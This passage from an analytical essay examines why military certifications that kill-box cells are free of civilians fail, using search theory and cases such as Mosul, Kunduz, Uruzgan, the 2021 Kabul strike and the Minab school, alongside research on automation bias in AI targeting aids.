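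Small chances of error add up across cells. If each of 100 independent cells has a 4 per cent chance of being falsely cleared, the chance of at least one false clearance is 1 − 0.96¹⁰⁰, or about 98 per cent, and the expected number is four. If the cells share a cause of error, such as a bank of fog over half of them, the false clearances will tend to cluster, but the expected number is still four.

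### What sets the detection probability in practice

The best public evidence on what aerial surveillance misses comes from the American air war against the Islamic State (ISIS). Azmat Khan obtained 1,311 of the Pentagon's confidential assessments of reported civilian casualties in Iraq and Syria between September 2014 and January 2018. Khan analysed them in a December 2021 New York Times article, reprinted on the Pulitzer Prizes' *Finalist* page, and the newspaper also visited many of the strike sites.

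Roofs are the most obvious obstacle, but an overhead camera can also miss people who are outdoors. On 15 June 2016 an aircraft hit an ISIS fighter on a motorcycle near Mosul University and also killed five civilians on a busy shopping street. Khan records that one man was in the tree-filled courtyard of his house, another was at a fruit stand under a blue tarpaulin, a third was under the awning of an ice cream shop, and a father and daughter were sitting in a parked car. The trees, tarpaulin, awning and car roof might have hidden all five from an overhead camera.

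Heat-sensing cameras help at night and through smoke or light fog. According to CorpWatch's *Drone, Inc*, humidity, rain and distance degrade their pictures, and the cameras are less reliable on hot days and in cities, which have many heat sources. They cannot show people under trees, in basements or in bunkers, and a well-placed blanket can hide a person's warmth.

Time of day changes who is outside. Analysts reported no civilian presence in places where Khan found that families had been sleeping through the days of the Ramadan fast or staying in from the midsummer heat. In February 2017 American officers planned a strike on a hospital in Mosul that they believed only ISIS was using. Analysts had seen children there in pictures from the week before, and the officers decided that attacking at night would solve the problem. The strike killed four civilians and injured six. A night flight over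 a village will show even fewer people outdoors, although more residents are probably at home.

The width *w* depends on how far the operator zooms in. A close view shows whether a figure is carrying a rifle, but leaves out the next street. Before a strike at a funeral in Mosul, the Americans used both of their available surveillance aircraft to zoom in on the target because he was important. The strike injured two civilians, and the military concluded in its review that one more aircraft could have watched the wider scene. A camera's angle can also hide people. In January 2017 an aircraft bombed a building in East Mosul that had only partly collapsed after a first hit. Reviewers later saw four adults and four children moving inside the building in the recorded images, but the drone's angle had hidden them from the strike team.

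The time *t* was often very short because drones were scarce, particularly during the battles for Mosul and Raqqa. Khan found that analysts sometimes relied on "collateral scans" as brief as 11 seconds. In the invented cell above, an 11-second search would lower the chance of civilians from 20 per cent to 19.5. The real scans covered much smaller areas, so a camera could view the whole scene at once, but 11 seconds is still too short for someone indoors to come out. *“Mistakes” in War* (2024), an academic article that Khan co-wrote, describes two strikes on supposed ISIS headquarters in the Syrian town of Tabqa. One had a minute of footage and the other less than two, although both buildings stood in densely populated areas. In its own review, the military judged the second recording too short, too coarse and too far from the target to show whether civilians were there.

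Jamming also shortens *t*. Search time includes only the minutes when pictures reach someone who can refuse to sign, so a ten-minute flight with six minutes of broken video is a four-minute search. If jamming also disrupts satellite navigation, the drone may film part of the neighbouring cell while the log records full coverage of the assigned cell. A drone could store its pictures and bring them back, but no one would see them until it returned.

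Civilians under bombardment hide from aircraft, much as submarines hide from searchers. Khan found that neighbours gathered in one house or a few for safety, although some Pentagon documents assume that residents leave their houses when they hear aircraft approaching. If three people move about separately, and the drone has an independent 83 per cent chance of finding each of them, it will miss all three less than once in 200 searches. If they sit together in a back room, it will find all of them or none, so having more people there no longer makes detection more likely.

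In July 2016, an American special operations task force bombed three "staging areas" in the Syrian hamlet of Tokhar after concluding that fighters were gathering there and no civilians were present. It struck shortly before three in the morning and reported 85 fighters killed. Every night for a month, some 200 villagers had been walking to four houses at the edge of the hamlet, as far as possible from the fighting. Survivors said they had been reassured by the drones overhead in the preceding weeks, because they assumed the Americans knew they were there. The military later accepted that between seven and 24 civilians might have died. The Times counted more than 120.

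### Why more passes may add little

In Koopman's formula, each moment of searching has an independent chance of detection. That is reasonable for a ship crossing open water at random, but the reasons a drone misses a family usually last longer than one pass. If they are in the cellar at 13:00, they are probably still there at 13:10. The same wall blocks the same camera angle, and the same cloud may stay for two days. A second pass mostly finds people whom the first missed by chance, such as a man who was walking behind a shed.

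The commander can reduce this dependence by changing the conditions. A flight at dawn may catch people fetching water, and a camera coming from the north shows walls that can't be seen from the south. A different kind of evidence helps more. Suppose a third of families are in cellars, and after the ten-minute flight someone telephones the neighbours, which has a 70 per cent chance of revealing a family wherever it is hiding. If the neighbours report nobody, the chance that a family is there falls from 10 per cent to about 3 per cent. Flying the drone for the rest of the week instead would leave it above 7 per cent.

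### The strike that killed Weinstein and Lo Porto

A strike in Pakistan shows that hundreds of hours of video may not reveal everyone inside a compound. In January 2015, CIA drones fired missiles at a guarded al-Qaeda compound in the Shawal Valley, near the Afghan border. *Deaths of 2 Western hostages won't end U.S. drone strikes* (Los Angeles Times, 2015) dates the strike to January 14, while CorpWatch dates it to January 15. The missiles killed Ahmed Farouq, an American al-Qaeda leader. They also killed two aid workers whom the group was holding hostage, Warren Weinstein, 73, an American, and Giovanni Lo Porto, 37, an Italian.

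The CIA had gathered more than 400 hours of video over several weeks, and had watched almost continuously in the last days before the strike. It also used the drone's heat sensors to check that nobody else was hiding inside the compound, according to a Wall Street Journal report that CorpWatch quotes. Analysts were certain that it had exactly four occupants, the Portland Press Herald reported. After the strike, they watched on the drone's video as people carried six bodies out of the rubble.

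In the White House's *Press Briefing by Press Secretary Josh Earnest, 4/23/2015* (2015), Earnest said that officials had concluded with near certainty that al-Qaeda leaders used the compound and that the strike would harm no civilians. Only the first conclusion was right. Officials had based both on the same surveillance. Seeing militants on the video was enough to support the first, but the second also required that nobody could be in the compound for weeks without appearing, which the video could not establish.

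*Sorry for killing your son, CIA tells drone strike victim's family* (Bureau of Investigative Journalism, 2016) includes an account by the family's lawyer, Andrea Saccucci, of what officials later told him. They said independent analysts had examined the operation twice, looking at the intelligence from before the strike and at what happened afterwards. The analysts concluded that everyone had followed the guidelines and that no available information gave even a remote reason to suspect that civilians were there.

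Press reports say that the captors kept the two men underground. This fits an Italian autopsy, which found no blast wounds on Lo Porto and suggested that he had suffocated. But Saccucci found it hard to believe that the hostages had spent 24 hours a day underground for a month, and a senior official told the Bureau of Investigative Journalism that the surveillance had been "near-persistent" but not constant. Longer coverage might have found the hostages if they came up during gaps in the surveillance, but not if they never came up. The public evidence does not settle which happened, because the autopsy is evidence only of where Lo Porto died.

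If the hours of video were independent, as Koopman's model assumes, and each had a one per cent chance of showing a hostage, 400 hours would have had a 98 per cent chance of showing one. The miss doesn't prove on its own that the hours were dependent, because some searches with a two per cent chance of failing will still fail in a long drone campaign, and this case is famous because it failed. But a locked cellar would explain the failure without bad luck.

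The analysts also had some reason to think that a guarded al-Qaeda compound might hold hostages. The Daily Beast's *CIA Might Have Seen Hostage It Killed* cites a Washington Post report that the CIA had earlier spotted an apparent Western hostage in al-Qaeda's custody in Pakistan but had not kept watching him. Suppose an analyst had initially estimated a 5 per cent chance that the compound held a hostage underground. Because the sensors could not detect anyone underground, that estimate should still have been 5 per cent after 400 hours of surveillance.

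Adam Schiff, then the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, said that demanding more proof could mean "the end of these types of counterterrorism operations". The CIA spent those 400 hours watching a single compound. A commander who spent ten minutes watching a square kilometre of houses would have 1/2,400 of that observation time, spread over a far larger area.

### Three days of watching in al-Jadida

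In Mosul, observers missed more than a hundred people. On 17 March 2017, a coalition aircraft dropped a 500-pound bomb on a house in the al-Jadida district because Iraqi soldiers had reported two ISIS snipers firing from its second storey. Brigadier General Matthew Isler, who led the American investigation, found that the house collapsed, killing 101 civilians inside and four next door (*Executive Summary of the Investigation of the Alleged Civilian Casualty Incident*, 2017). Witnesses reported 36 more people, whose fate investigators could not establish.

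Iraqi troops had held the same line for three days, and Isler writes that they had watched the sector continuously and had a direct view of the house. Coalition drones had also flown over the district. Nobody had seen any of the 101 to 137 people who sheltered in the house go in or move about. On the morning of the attack, the Iraqi observers had identified no civilians in the sector. A commander asked to certify at eight o'clock that the sector was free of civilians could have cited three days of observation from the ground and the air.

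The people went unseen for ordinary reasons. Air Force Times (2017) reports that the soldiers had blind spots on the north side of the house and that bad weather hindered the drones on 15 and 16 March. *Pentagon* (Copp, 2017) adds that the weather was still poor on the day of the strike. Most of the people were in the basement. Fighters had knocked holes through the walls between buildings and could move around without crossing a street.

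Isler concluded that the officer who approved the strike "could not have predicted" that civilians were in the house. That may be true of this building, but according to the same report, coalition surveillance had shown ISIS driving families out of their homes in the district. Unless someone saw those families leave the area, each eviction made it more likely that the remaining houses were crowded, and residents told investigators they had picked this one because it was the strongest in the neighbourhood. An officer who counted the evicted families as well as the people visible would have had reason to expect a full basement somewhere in the sector.

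Isler says the house collapsed because ISIS had stored explosives there with more than four times the explosive content of the bomb. According to Rudaw, several residents told the Associated Press that there had been no fighters or explosives inside. The dispute affects who was responsible for the deaths, but not why the observers missed the people in the basement. The owner had invited them in, and Isler says ISIS also knew they were there.

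### How often nobody noticed the civilians

The Pentagon judged 216 of the casualty reports in Khan's collection to be credible. Failure to detect civilians played a part in about a fifth of these cases, and in a slightly smaller share of the deaths and injuries. At the credible sites the Times visited, it played a part in 37 per cent of cases and accounted for nearly three-quarters of the civilians killed or hurt. A strike on a house that the attackers believe is empty can kill a whole group of people sheltering inside, which helps explain why the share of casualties at these sites was much higher than the share of cases.

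The two sets of figures probably differ because the Pentagon's assessors relied mainly on video, while reporters who went to the sites could ask survivors who had been inside. On video, the roof that hid people before a strike could also hide their bodies afterwards. However, the Times found exact locations and witnesses for only 35 credible cases, which may not be typical of the rest. *“Mistakes” in War* argues that its count of mistakes is probably too low because it leaves out the reports that the military wrongly rejected.

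These shares describe only strikes in which civilians came to harm, so they do not give the probability that a certificate is false. A commander needs to know how often an area was occupied among all the areas where a search found nobody. Calculating that requires the number of searches that rightly found nobody, but the files contain only cases in which someone alleged casualties. The figures do show that the failure was common enough to matter in a campaign with good cameras and control of the air. CNA (2018), a research organisation that works for the US Navy, attributes about half of the civilian casualties that American forces caused in Afghanistan to another error, in which soldiers mistook civilians they saw for fighters.

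### What AI detection can change

Software that detects people in aerial video could prevent some of these failures. In many of Khan's cases, civilians were visible in the footage, but the analysts didn't notice them or didn't mention them in their messages before the strike. A program can examine every frame from every drone without getting tired, and can draw a box around a small figure at the edge of the screen while the analyst is watching an armed man.

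In Koopman's formula, noticing more of the people in view has the same effect as widening the sweep. Suppose that tired analysts overlook a fifth of the people who pass through the picture, so that the effective width in the invented cell is 160 metres instead of 200. With a third of families in cellars, the chance that civilians are present after a ten-minute search finds nobody is then 10.9 per cent. Software that detected everyone in the picture would restore the width to 200 metres and lower the chance to 10.0 per cent. Doubling the width to 400 metres would lower it to 8.1 per cent, the same as doubling the flying time. The limit stays at 7.7 per cent because the software examines the same pictures as the analysts, and families in cellars don't appear in them.

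Software could lower that limit only by using other clues. Smoke from a stovepipe, fresh footprints, washing on a line or a generator that is warm at night can reveal people whom no camera shows. Each clue also produces false alarms. For example, a family may leave its washing behind when it departs. If a program flags half the houses in a village, the commander has to investigate them all, give up the certificate or start ignoring the flags. Ignoring them would mean relying on the analysts again.

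Accuracy figures for such software usually leave out people the camera can't see. Developers test a detector on pictures in which human annotators have marked the visible people, and report the share of them it finds. If that share is 95 per cent and a third of a village's residents are in cellars, the detector finds at most 63 per cent of the residents, even if the drone films every metre of the village. A commander needs to know the chance of detecting people who may be hiding, which a trial could measure. An army could put volunteers in a training village, let them hide in cellars and under trees as they would in a war, and send up a drone crew that doesn't know how many people are there, if any. It would have to repeat the trial in rain, at night and under jamming, because a detection probability measured on a clear morning is of little use for certifying an area in fog.

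## Mistaking civilians for fighters, and other errors of human judgement

Even when a search finds everyone in a cell, the commander may wrongly certify it as free of civilians, because the people watching may mistake a civilian for an enemy. She expects enemy soldiers in the cell, so she can't refuse to sign just because a drone has filmed people there. Someone has to decide who they are, usually from overhead video, without hearing them speak or knowing why they came.

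### How often it happens

According to CNA, mistaking civilians for fighters caused about half of the civilian casualties from American forces in Afghanistan. That figure draws on studies by the analyst Larry Lewis. Attacks on real targets that also hit civilians nobody had noticed were about as common a cause.

Khan's files on the air war against the Islamic State give a lower share. Misidentification played a part in only 4 per cent of the cases that the Pentagon accepted as credible. At the credible sites that the New York Times visited, it was a major factor in 17 per cent of cases and accounted for nearly a third of the dead and injured. Some of the difference from Afghanistan is probably due to the kind of fighting. Soldiers on the ground there often fired at people they thought were about to attack them, while the files from Iraq and Syria cover air strikes, many of them on buildings.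 The military's own figure may be low because its assessors relied mainly on video and could repeat the strike team's mistake, recording a dead civilian as a fighter.

Soldiers who mistake civilians for fighters often have plausible reasons. In May 2011, American soldiers at a mountain post in Kunar province, which had been attacked every day for a week, saw four people digging and moving rocks on a nearby ridge. None wore a headscarf, so the soldiers took them for men, and one seemed to have a weapon slung across the back. The commander approved an attack in self-defence. It killed a girl and wounded four other people, all aged between 6 and 17. According to CNA, they had been cutting grass for their animals with metal sickles and using their headscarves to carry it. The soldiers had also seen only four of the five people they hit.

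Even accurate observers mistake many civilians for fighters where fighters are rare. Suppose one adult in ten in a district is a fighter, and analysts correctly classify 90 per cent of fighters and 90 per cent of civilians. Among 1,000 adults, they recognise 90 of the 100 fighters and wrongly label 90 of the 900 civilians as fighters. Half of the people they label as fighters are civilians.

Recognising a single civilian is enough for the commander to refuse to sign the certificate, so misidentification leads to a wrong certificate only if analysts mistake every civilian in the cell for a fighter. If a cell holds five civilians and analysts have an independent 10 per cent chance of misjudging each one, they will misjudge all five in only one in 100,000 such cells. But analysts often judge a group as a whole. If the five are travelling in one truck and analysts have a 10 per cent chance of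 mistaking it for an enemy truck, the chance of misjudging all five is also 10 per cent.

### Uruzgan: how a doubt disappears between the screen and the commander

Early on 21 February 2010, an American special forces team landed in western Uruzgan, in southern Afghanistan, with Afghan soldiers and police. While they waited for daylight to search the area, they received intelligence that the enemy was going to attack. The crew of a Predator drone saw two off-road vehicles driving towards the team and assumed they carried enemy fighters.

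The crew watched for about three and a half hours, and in that time a pickup truck joined the other two vehicles. The convoy changed direction several times, stopped so that the passengers could pray, and moved away until it was about 12 kilometres from the team. Helicopters then attacked it with missiles and rockets. The pilots stopped when they saw people running from the vehicles in brightly coloured clothes, which in Afghanistan usually meant women. The passengers were civilians. Holder (2021), in *The Compliance Trap and the Protection of Civilians*, puts the number of dead at at least 16 and possibly as many as 23.

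Image analysts at another base, trained to interpret the Predator's video, had told the crew that children were present. The analysts had no direct link to the special forces team, so their observations had to go through the crew, whose own descriptions to the team were often more aggressive. According to CNA, the team, which decided to attack, never learned that the analysts had reported children.

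The radio transcript shows that the crew responded to these reports by doubting that children would be out at that hour and complaining that the analysts were quick to report children but slow to report rifles. Later they talked about an adolescent instead of a child, and one of them remarked that teenagers can fight. An American general who investigated the attack called the crew's reporting inaccurate and unprofessional. The helicopter pilots had been told that the convoy was an immediate threat, and learned otherwise only when they saw the passengers after firing.

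Doubts can disappear even when everyone in the chain is fairly conscientious. If an analyst, a drone crew and a staff officer each pass on a doubt seven times in ten, it reaches the commander only 34 per cent of the time. When a report contains no doubts, the commander can't tell whether someone removed them. A certificate could reduce this loss if its evidence included the analysts' original timestamped messages alongside the summary the commander received.

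Holder thinks the crew and the ground team misjudged the passengers because they wanted to strike, not only because of poor communication. They needed three findings for a strike to comply with their rules: weapons in the vehicles, men of military age, and movements that they could describe as tactical manoeuvring. They looked for evidence of each and explained away the women and children. Holder doesn't accuse them of knowingly attacking civilians, but argues that they never considered that the passengers might not be insurgents.

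This is one case, and Holder acknowledges that no comparable data exist to show how common such behaviour is. But the investigators treated most of it as ordinary practice, which suggests that other crews behaved similarly. Staff certifying a kill box would have a similar list of findings to complete. If the operation depends on activating cell 7 by 14:00, they may spend the morning collecting reasons to call the men in the cell fighters, and produce a well-documented but false certificate.

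### Kunduz: seven assurances from one informant

Five months before Uruzgan, a German commander was told directly that an area held no civilians. On 3 September 2009, Taliban fighters seized two fuel tankers near Kunduz, in northern Afghanistan, and got them stuck on a sandbank in a river. Colonel Georg Klein, who commanded the German base nearby, feared that the fighters would use the tankers as bombs to attack it.

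An American bomber found the tankers shortly after midnight, and two fighter jets later took over and watched for about forty minutes. Their heat-sensing cameras showed dozens of people around the tankers but not who they were. Klein relied on an Afghan informant to identify them, and the informant said that everyone there was an insurgent. German prosecutors found that Klein's staff checked with him by telephone at least seven times and that he gave the same answer each time.

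The jets' crews suggested flying low over the sandbank first to scatter the crowd. The Germans refused and told the crews that friendly troops were in contact with the enemy, which was not true. At about ten to two, one of the jets dropped two 500-pound bombs. Many of the people on the sandbank were villagers who had come to collect free fuel. Nobody has established how many died, but Germany later paid the families of 91 dead and 11 badly injured people. Prosecutors closed their case against Klein in 2010, largely because he had believed no civilians were present. In *Hanan v. Germany* (2021), brought by a father who had lost two young sons, the European Court of Human Rights found that Germany had investigated adequately.

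Seven telephone calls to one informant are closer to one piece of evidence than to seven. If he was lying, or couldn't tell villagers from fighters in the dark, he would probably give the same answer every time. Suppose an informant wrongly reports "only insurgents" in 20 per cent of cases where villagers are present. Seven independent informants with that error rate would all be wrong in about one in 78,000 such cases, but all seven calls to the same man could still be wrong in 20 per cent of them.

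The informant's description of the tankers and their surroundings matched the video, which made him more credible. The match was good evidence that he knew where the tankers were, but much weaker evidence that he was right about the people beside them, because the cameras couldn't confirm that part of his report. A commander who relies on an informant to certify that a kill box is free of civilians therefore needs to ask whether anyone has checked that specific claim.

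### Kabul: eight hours with the wrong man

On 29 August 2021, an American drone strike killed ten civilians in Kabul, seven of them children. Three days earlier, a suicide bomber had killed 13 American service members and about 170 Afghans outside the airport. The Americans had intelligence that another attack was coming, possibly in a white Toyota Corolla, and they began following one after it stopped at a building they associated with the Islamic State.

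The driver was Zemari Ahmadi, who worked for an American aid organisation. The strike team watched him for about eight hours as he drove around the city on errands, picked up colleagues and loaded containers into the car. They concluded that the containers held explosives, but they held water that Ahmadi was taking home. The drone fired as he arrived in the courtyard of his house, where his family's children had come out to meet him.

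After reporters identified Ahmadi, the military accepted that he was innocent. Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force's inspector general, investigated and in November 2021 blamed confirmation bias, mistakes in carrying out the strike and failures of communication. He found no violation of the law. The video showed a child in the courtyard about two minutes before the launch, but he thought someone watching in real time could easily have missed the child.

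The team therefore made both errors that can make a certificate false. They misjudged a man they could see, and did not notice the children beside him. The first error probably contributed to the second, because a team that thinks it is watching a bomber about to attack has little reason to wait for his family to appear.

The team watched Ahmadi for eight hours without correcting the original mistake, partly because they compared his day with a bomber's. An aid worker in Kabul also visits several addresses, gives people lifts and loads heavy containers into a car. The team could learn from these events only by asking how much more likely they were if the driver was a bomber than if he was not.

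Suppose the team started with a 10 per cent chance that he was a bomber, then saw five suspicious events and judged each twice as likely for a bomber as for anyone else. If the events were independent, the chance would rise to 78 per cent. If all five followed from a single fact, such as his making deliveries, they should count as about one event, and the chance would rise only to 18 per cent. If aid workers do these things as often as bombers, the chance would still be 10 per cent even after eight hours of watching.

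### Confirmation bias, and what reduces it

Confirmation bias is the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes and to read unclear evidence as support for it. It is especially dangerous when several observers share the same belief, because their agreement looks like independent confirmation.

Ray Ramos, who led an American Ranger platoon, describes such a case in *We Shot the Wrong People* (2026). In August 2009, the platoon was twenty hours into a firefight in the mountains of Khost, Afghanistan, and had already taken casualties. Intercepted radio messages indicated that the enemy was tracking the patrol and closing in. Snipers with powerful scopes reported enemy movement, and the machine-gun team confirmed it. "Every input I had pointed in the same direction," Ramos writes. Ramos authorised them to fire, and they fired on the wrong location. Two Rangers were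 wounded, one of whom nearly lost his eyesight.

The intercepts may have been accurate, since an enemy can be closing in even when the people a sniper sees are friendly. But they would have led the snipers and machine-gunners to expect enemies, so the three reports were probably less independent than they seemed. This is one man's account, given seventeen years later, of a decision made under fire. A commander who certifies a cell from a headquarters should be less tired and frightened, but may still receive three reports that all stem from the same intercept.

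From 2009, the NATO force in Afghanistan tried to reduce such errors by making more decisions before the moment of firing. Planners considered the risks to civilians and looked for alternatives, such as placing snipers in advance so that troops would need fewer bombs. Intelligence staff studied the "pattern of life", meaning what people in a place normally do, so that soldiers would be less likely to mistake grass-cutting or a dawn journey for preparations to attack. According to CNA, the force caused fewer civilian casualties over time, with no apparent harm to its missions.

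This is probably the best evidence for Carey's idea that commanders should use their judgement earlier, when they have time to think. But the force changed several things at once, so we can't tell from the fall in casualties how much each change helped. The bombing near Kunduz and the attack in Uruzgan also happened after the new commander had issued stricter guidance. Deciding earlier helps if someone uses the extra time to learn what is normal in an area, but otherwise it gives a mistaken belief more time to spread through the staff.

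### Do people defer to machines?

A commander who uses software to identify who is in a cell may accept its output too readily, which researchers call automation bias. The opposite, algorithmic aversion, is reluctance to rely on a machine even when it is right.

In a flight-simulator experiment published in 1992, Kathleen Mosier and colleagues gave pilots signs of an engine fire. Some pilots had an automated checklist that wrongly recommended shutting down the other engine, and 75 per cent of them deferred to it, although their cockpit instruments contradicted the recommendation. Among pilots with a traditional checklist, 25 per cent made the same mistake.

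*Black Box Warfare*, by contrast, found strong evidence of algorithmic aversion among soldiers, especially when a strike would cause high collateral damage. Its two experiments used a close copy of a real AI system that recommends targets and involved 2,015 Israeli military personnel. The aversion shrank when the system explained its recommendations (abstract reproduced in Schneier, 2026, *AI for Military Support*).

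Shereshevsky (2026), in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, describes what appears to be the same research, done with Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross. Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from a machine. More detailed information eliminated the difference, and the team found no automation bias. Shereshevsky stresses that this is a single study with clear limitations, but notes that many lawyers and ethicists simply assume that officers will approve a machine's recommendations without scrutiny.

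The result is a good reason not to assume that every signer will defer, but it offers limited reassurance about certificates because it concerns only how willing people are to approve a strike. An officer who approves fewer strikes does not necessarily make fewer mistakes. The participants may have distrusted the machine too much, or trusted the human officers too much, as Klein trusted his informant. They were also most cautious when they expected high collateral damage, and an officer who reads that a cell contains no civilians would not have that reason for caution.

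The Australian Army Research Centre describes experiments in which AI-generated information made no detectable difference to people's decisions. The participants seemed confident enough in what they could see to decide without it. Someone certifying several square kilometres from a headquarters can't see the ground directly, and may depend on the software much more.

Samotin (2026), who compares 236 West Point cadets with a similar group of civilians, notes that evidence on how soldiers work with such systems is still limited. None of these experiments asked officers to certify an area, but such a test would be fairly easy to run. Researchers could give officers map cells that the software had classified, some of them wrongly, and compare how often the officers rejected correct and incorrect classifications.

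### Signing a map that software has drafted

If AI drafts the maps, as Carey expects, staff will send the commander a digital map overlay showing each cell and its proposed risk class. Suppose the software marks 100 cells as free of civilians and is wrong about ten. If the commander signs them all, ten certificates will be false, as many as if nobody had reviewed the overlay.

A suspicious commander may do no better. If she rejects 30 of the 100 cells at random, she will on average remove three of the false ones and leave seven among the 70 she signs, which is still 10 per cent. Fewer civilians will be at risk because she has activated fewer cells, but each certificate is as unreliable as before. To improve on the software, she has to reject false cells more often than true ones. To do that, she needs information the software lacked, or she has to notice an error in how it used the information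 it had.

| What the commander does with 100 proposed cells, ten of them false | Certificates signed | False certificates | Share false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signs everything | 100 | 10 | 10% |
| Rejects 30 at random | 70 | 7 | 10% |
| Rejects half of the false cells and 5 of the true ones | 90 | 5 | 5.6% |

An explanation helps only if it lets the commander spot a cell wrongly marked as free of civilians. An overlay might state that cell 7 is empty because "no civilian movement detected for 72 hours", but the commander can't tell from this whether the software counted twelve men at a well as fighters. If the overlay showed pictures of the men and the reason for the label, a local officer might recognise the well and know that farmers meet there.

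Rosen and Anderson-Samways argue in *AI Decision Support Systems* that commanders under time pressure find it difficult to verify such software's recommendations independently. They also identify a gap in the Pentagon's main rule on autonomy in weapons, Directive 3000.09, which covers fully or partly autonomous weapons but not software that analyses intelligence or recommends targets. Under Carey's scheme, the directive would therefore apply to the drone but not to the program that drafted the map of where it could attack freely.

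Software can also produce far more proposals than people can examine. Shereshevsky gives the example of a staff that finds a hundred lawful targets a year and an AI system that generates fifty a day. Shereshevsky is partly concerned about lawful destruction, because armies have often held back only because they lacked targets they could attack. Similarly, a commander with half an hour to sign fifty proposed cells can spend 36 seconds on each, which is too little time to read the analysts' messages, let alone question them.

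Members of Congress heard similar concerns on 16 September 2026, at a hearing on military AI in general, including software that helps officers choose targets. The Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) lists five witnesses, from Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch, the Carnegie Endowment, the Institute for Innovative Governance and the University of Massachusetts Boston. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that witnesses told the members that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-supported decisions.

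Human Rights Watch had gone further three months earlier. Its *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) calls for an immediate moratorium on using any AI system as the basis for targeting decisions until governments have agreed on rules. Such a moratorium would presumably also stop software from drafting cells in which weapons choose their own targets. But it would not have prevented the human errors at Kunduz, Uruzgan and Kabul, since none of those strikes depended on an AI recommendation.

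### Would machines judge better?

In *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, the law professor Kevin Jon Heller treats human error as a reason to favour autonomous weapons. He argues that critics compare machines with an ideal soldier who sees accurately, reasons calmly and controls fear and anger. Decades of psychological research suggest that no such soldier exists. Heller expects sensors and AI to improve until autonomous weapons comply with the law better than human soldiers ever have.

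Like Wood, Heller attributes the decision to kill to the people who set a weapon's targeting rules. Heller would replace the demand for "meaningful human control" with one for "meaningful human certification", which concerns whether people may rely on the weapon to comply with the law. In Carey's scheme, by contrast, a commander certifies who is in a particular area.

The cases in this section support much of the criticism of humans. A program that compared every report with the original video might have warned the Uruzgan team that the analysts had seen children. Ramos accepts that AI could have flagged contradictions in the sensor data that day in 2009, but opposes letting a machine make the final decision in close combat on the ground. Ramos argues that a crouching child in such combat may be playing, hiding, hurt or planting a bomb, and that AI cannot make the judgements about intentions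 and context needed to tell these apart.

The disagreement is partly about evidence that armies could collect. CNA suggests comparing how often autonomous and other weapons mistakenly attack civilians. If autonomous weapons made fewer of these mistakes, the legal duty to take feasible precautions might favour using them. The comparison would have to cover similar places and missions, because a weapon used only over open desert will have a better record than soldiers in a city, however well or badly it distinguishes civilians from fighters.

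But even if Heller is right about recognising people, better recognition does little to show that a cell is empty. In the thousand invented cells from the previous section, the ten-minute search filmed 111 families and missed 89, most of them in cellars. If analysts mistake one filmed family in ten for fighters, they wrongly clear about 11 more cells. The commander then signs 900 certificates, and 100 of them (11.1 per cent) are false. Software that made a tenth as many mistakes would lower the share to 10.1 per cent, and perfect recognition would lower it only to 10.0 per cent, because the search never filmed the other 89 families.

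Better recognition could still save some of those families later. If a family comes out of the cellar during the window, a weapon that reliably recognises civilians may leave them alone even though the certificate is false. This protection comes from the weapon rather than the certificate, and it is weaker if the same software drafts the map and guides the weapon. A program that mistakes a man's hoe for a rifle may mark his field as free of civilians and then attack him there, so the weapon's check would fail in the same cells as the certificate.

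A weapon can also kill people it never mistook for a target. In July 2026, a Russian drone apparently operating with no human in the loop exploded near a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia and killed three people, according to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026). Tu.no's *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina* (2026) reports that the drone was heading for the petrol station but hit a wall, and that the wreckage killed the civilians. Even if the drone could recognise petrol stations and civilians perfectly, that would not have protected people standing where it happened to crash.

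## How long a finding of absence stays true

Even a commander who has found and correctly identified everyone in a cell knows only who was there at the last observation. The certificate must also stay true until the window closes. For cell 7, that is at 15:00, two hours after the drone's last pass at 13:00. If the commander signs at 13:30, the evidence is already half an hour old. The weapons then wait another half-hour for the window to open at 14:00, and it stays open for an hour.

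Some facts go out of date faster than others. A man can cross a field in a few minutes, a family may move back into a farmhouse within days, and a barracks may take years to become a school. Evidence that is two hours old is therefore still very good for identifying a building, but poor for predicting who will be walking past it.

### The Minab school and the ten-year-old label

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, Tomahawk cruise missiles hit a primary school in the southern town of Minab during morning lessons. Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026) gives the local prosecutor's final count as 156 dead, 120 of them pupils. The school stood next to a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard, and its building had once belonged to the base.

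The building had changed use about ten years earlier. Human Rights Watch (2026) used satellite images to date the wall between the school and the base, and a new street entrance, to between February and September 2016. A Washington Post analysis carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) dates the wall to 2015. According to Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails* (2026), the school also had brightly painted walls, a sports field and a website that had been up for years. But the Defense Intelligence Agency, which supplies the Pentagon with target data, still labelled the building as part of the base. A preliminary military inquiry found that officers at Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, used this label to prepare the strike. They reportedly did not check it against current images.

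Three sources told CNN that officials ignored repeated software alerts to re-verify old intelligence before the Minab school strike, for reasons of "expediency", according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*. Another of CNN's sources, quoted by Common Dreams, said that the military "knew within days how the mistake happened". *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) summarizes Bloomberg's reporting that the Pentagon's own review reportedly blames outdated imagery, staff cuts and too much reliance on AI. These accounts come from leaks. On 20 October, Hegseth said that the investigation was continuing and that the Pentagon would publish its results "when the time comes", according to RIA Novosti's *Хегсет* (2026).

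A United Nations fact-finding mission concluded in September that the failure to update and confirm the intelligence went beyond negligence. Ynet's *UN says US strikes in Iran were war crimes* (2026) reports the mission's finding that American forces knew of a substantial risk of hitting a civilian building and acted recklessly. The mission also found that they had relied on insufficiently verified intelligence placing a senior Iranian commander at the site. If so, the planners combined a presumably recent report about a person with a building label that was about ten years out of date. A certificate with only one date would hide that difference in age.

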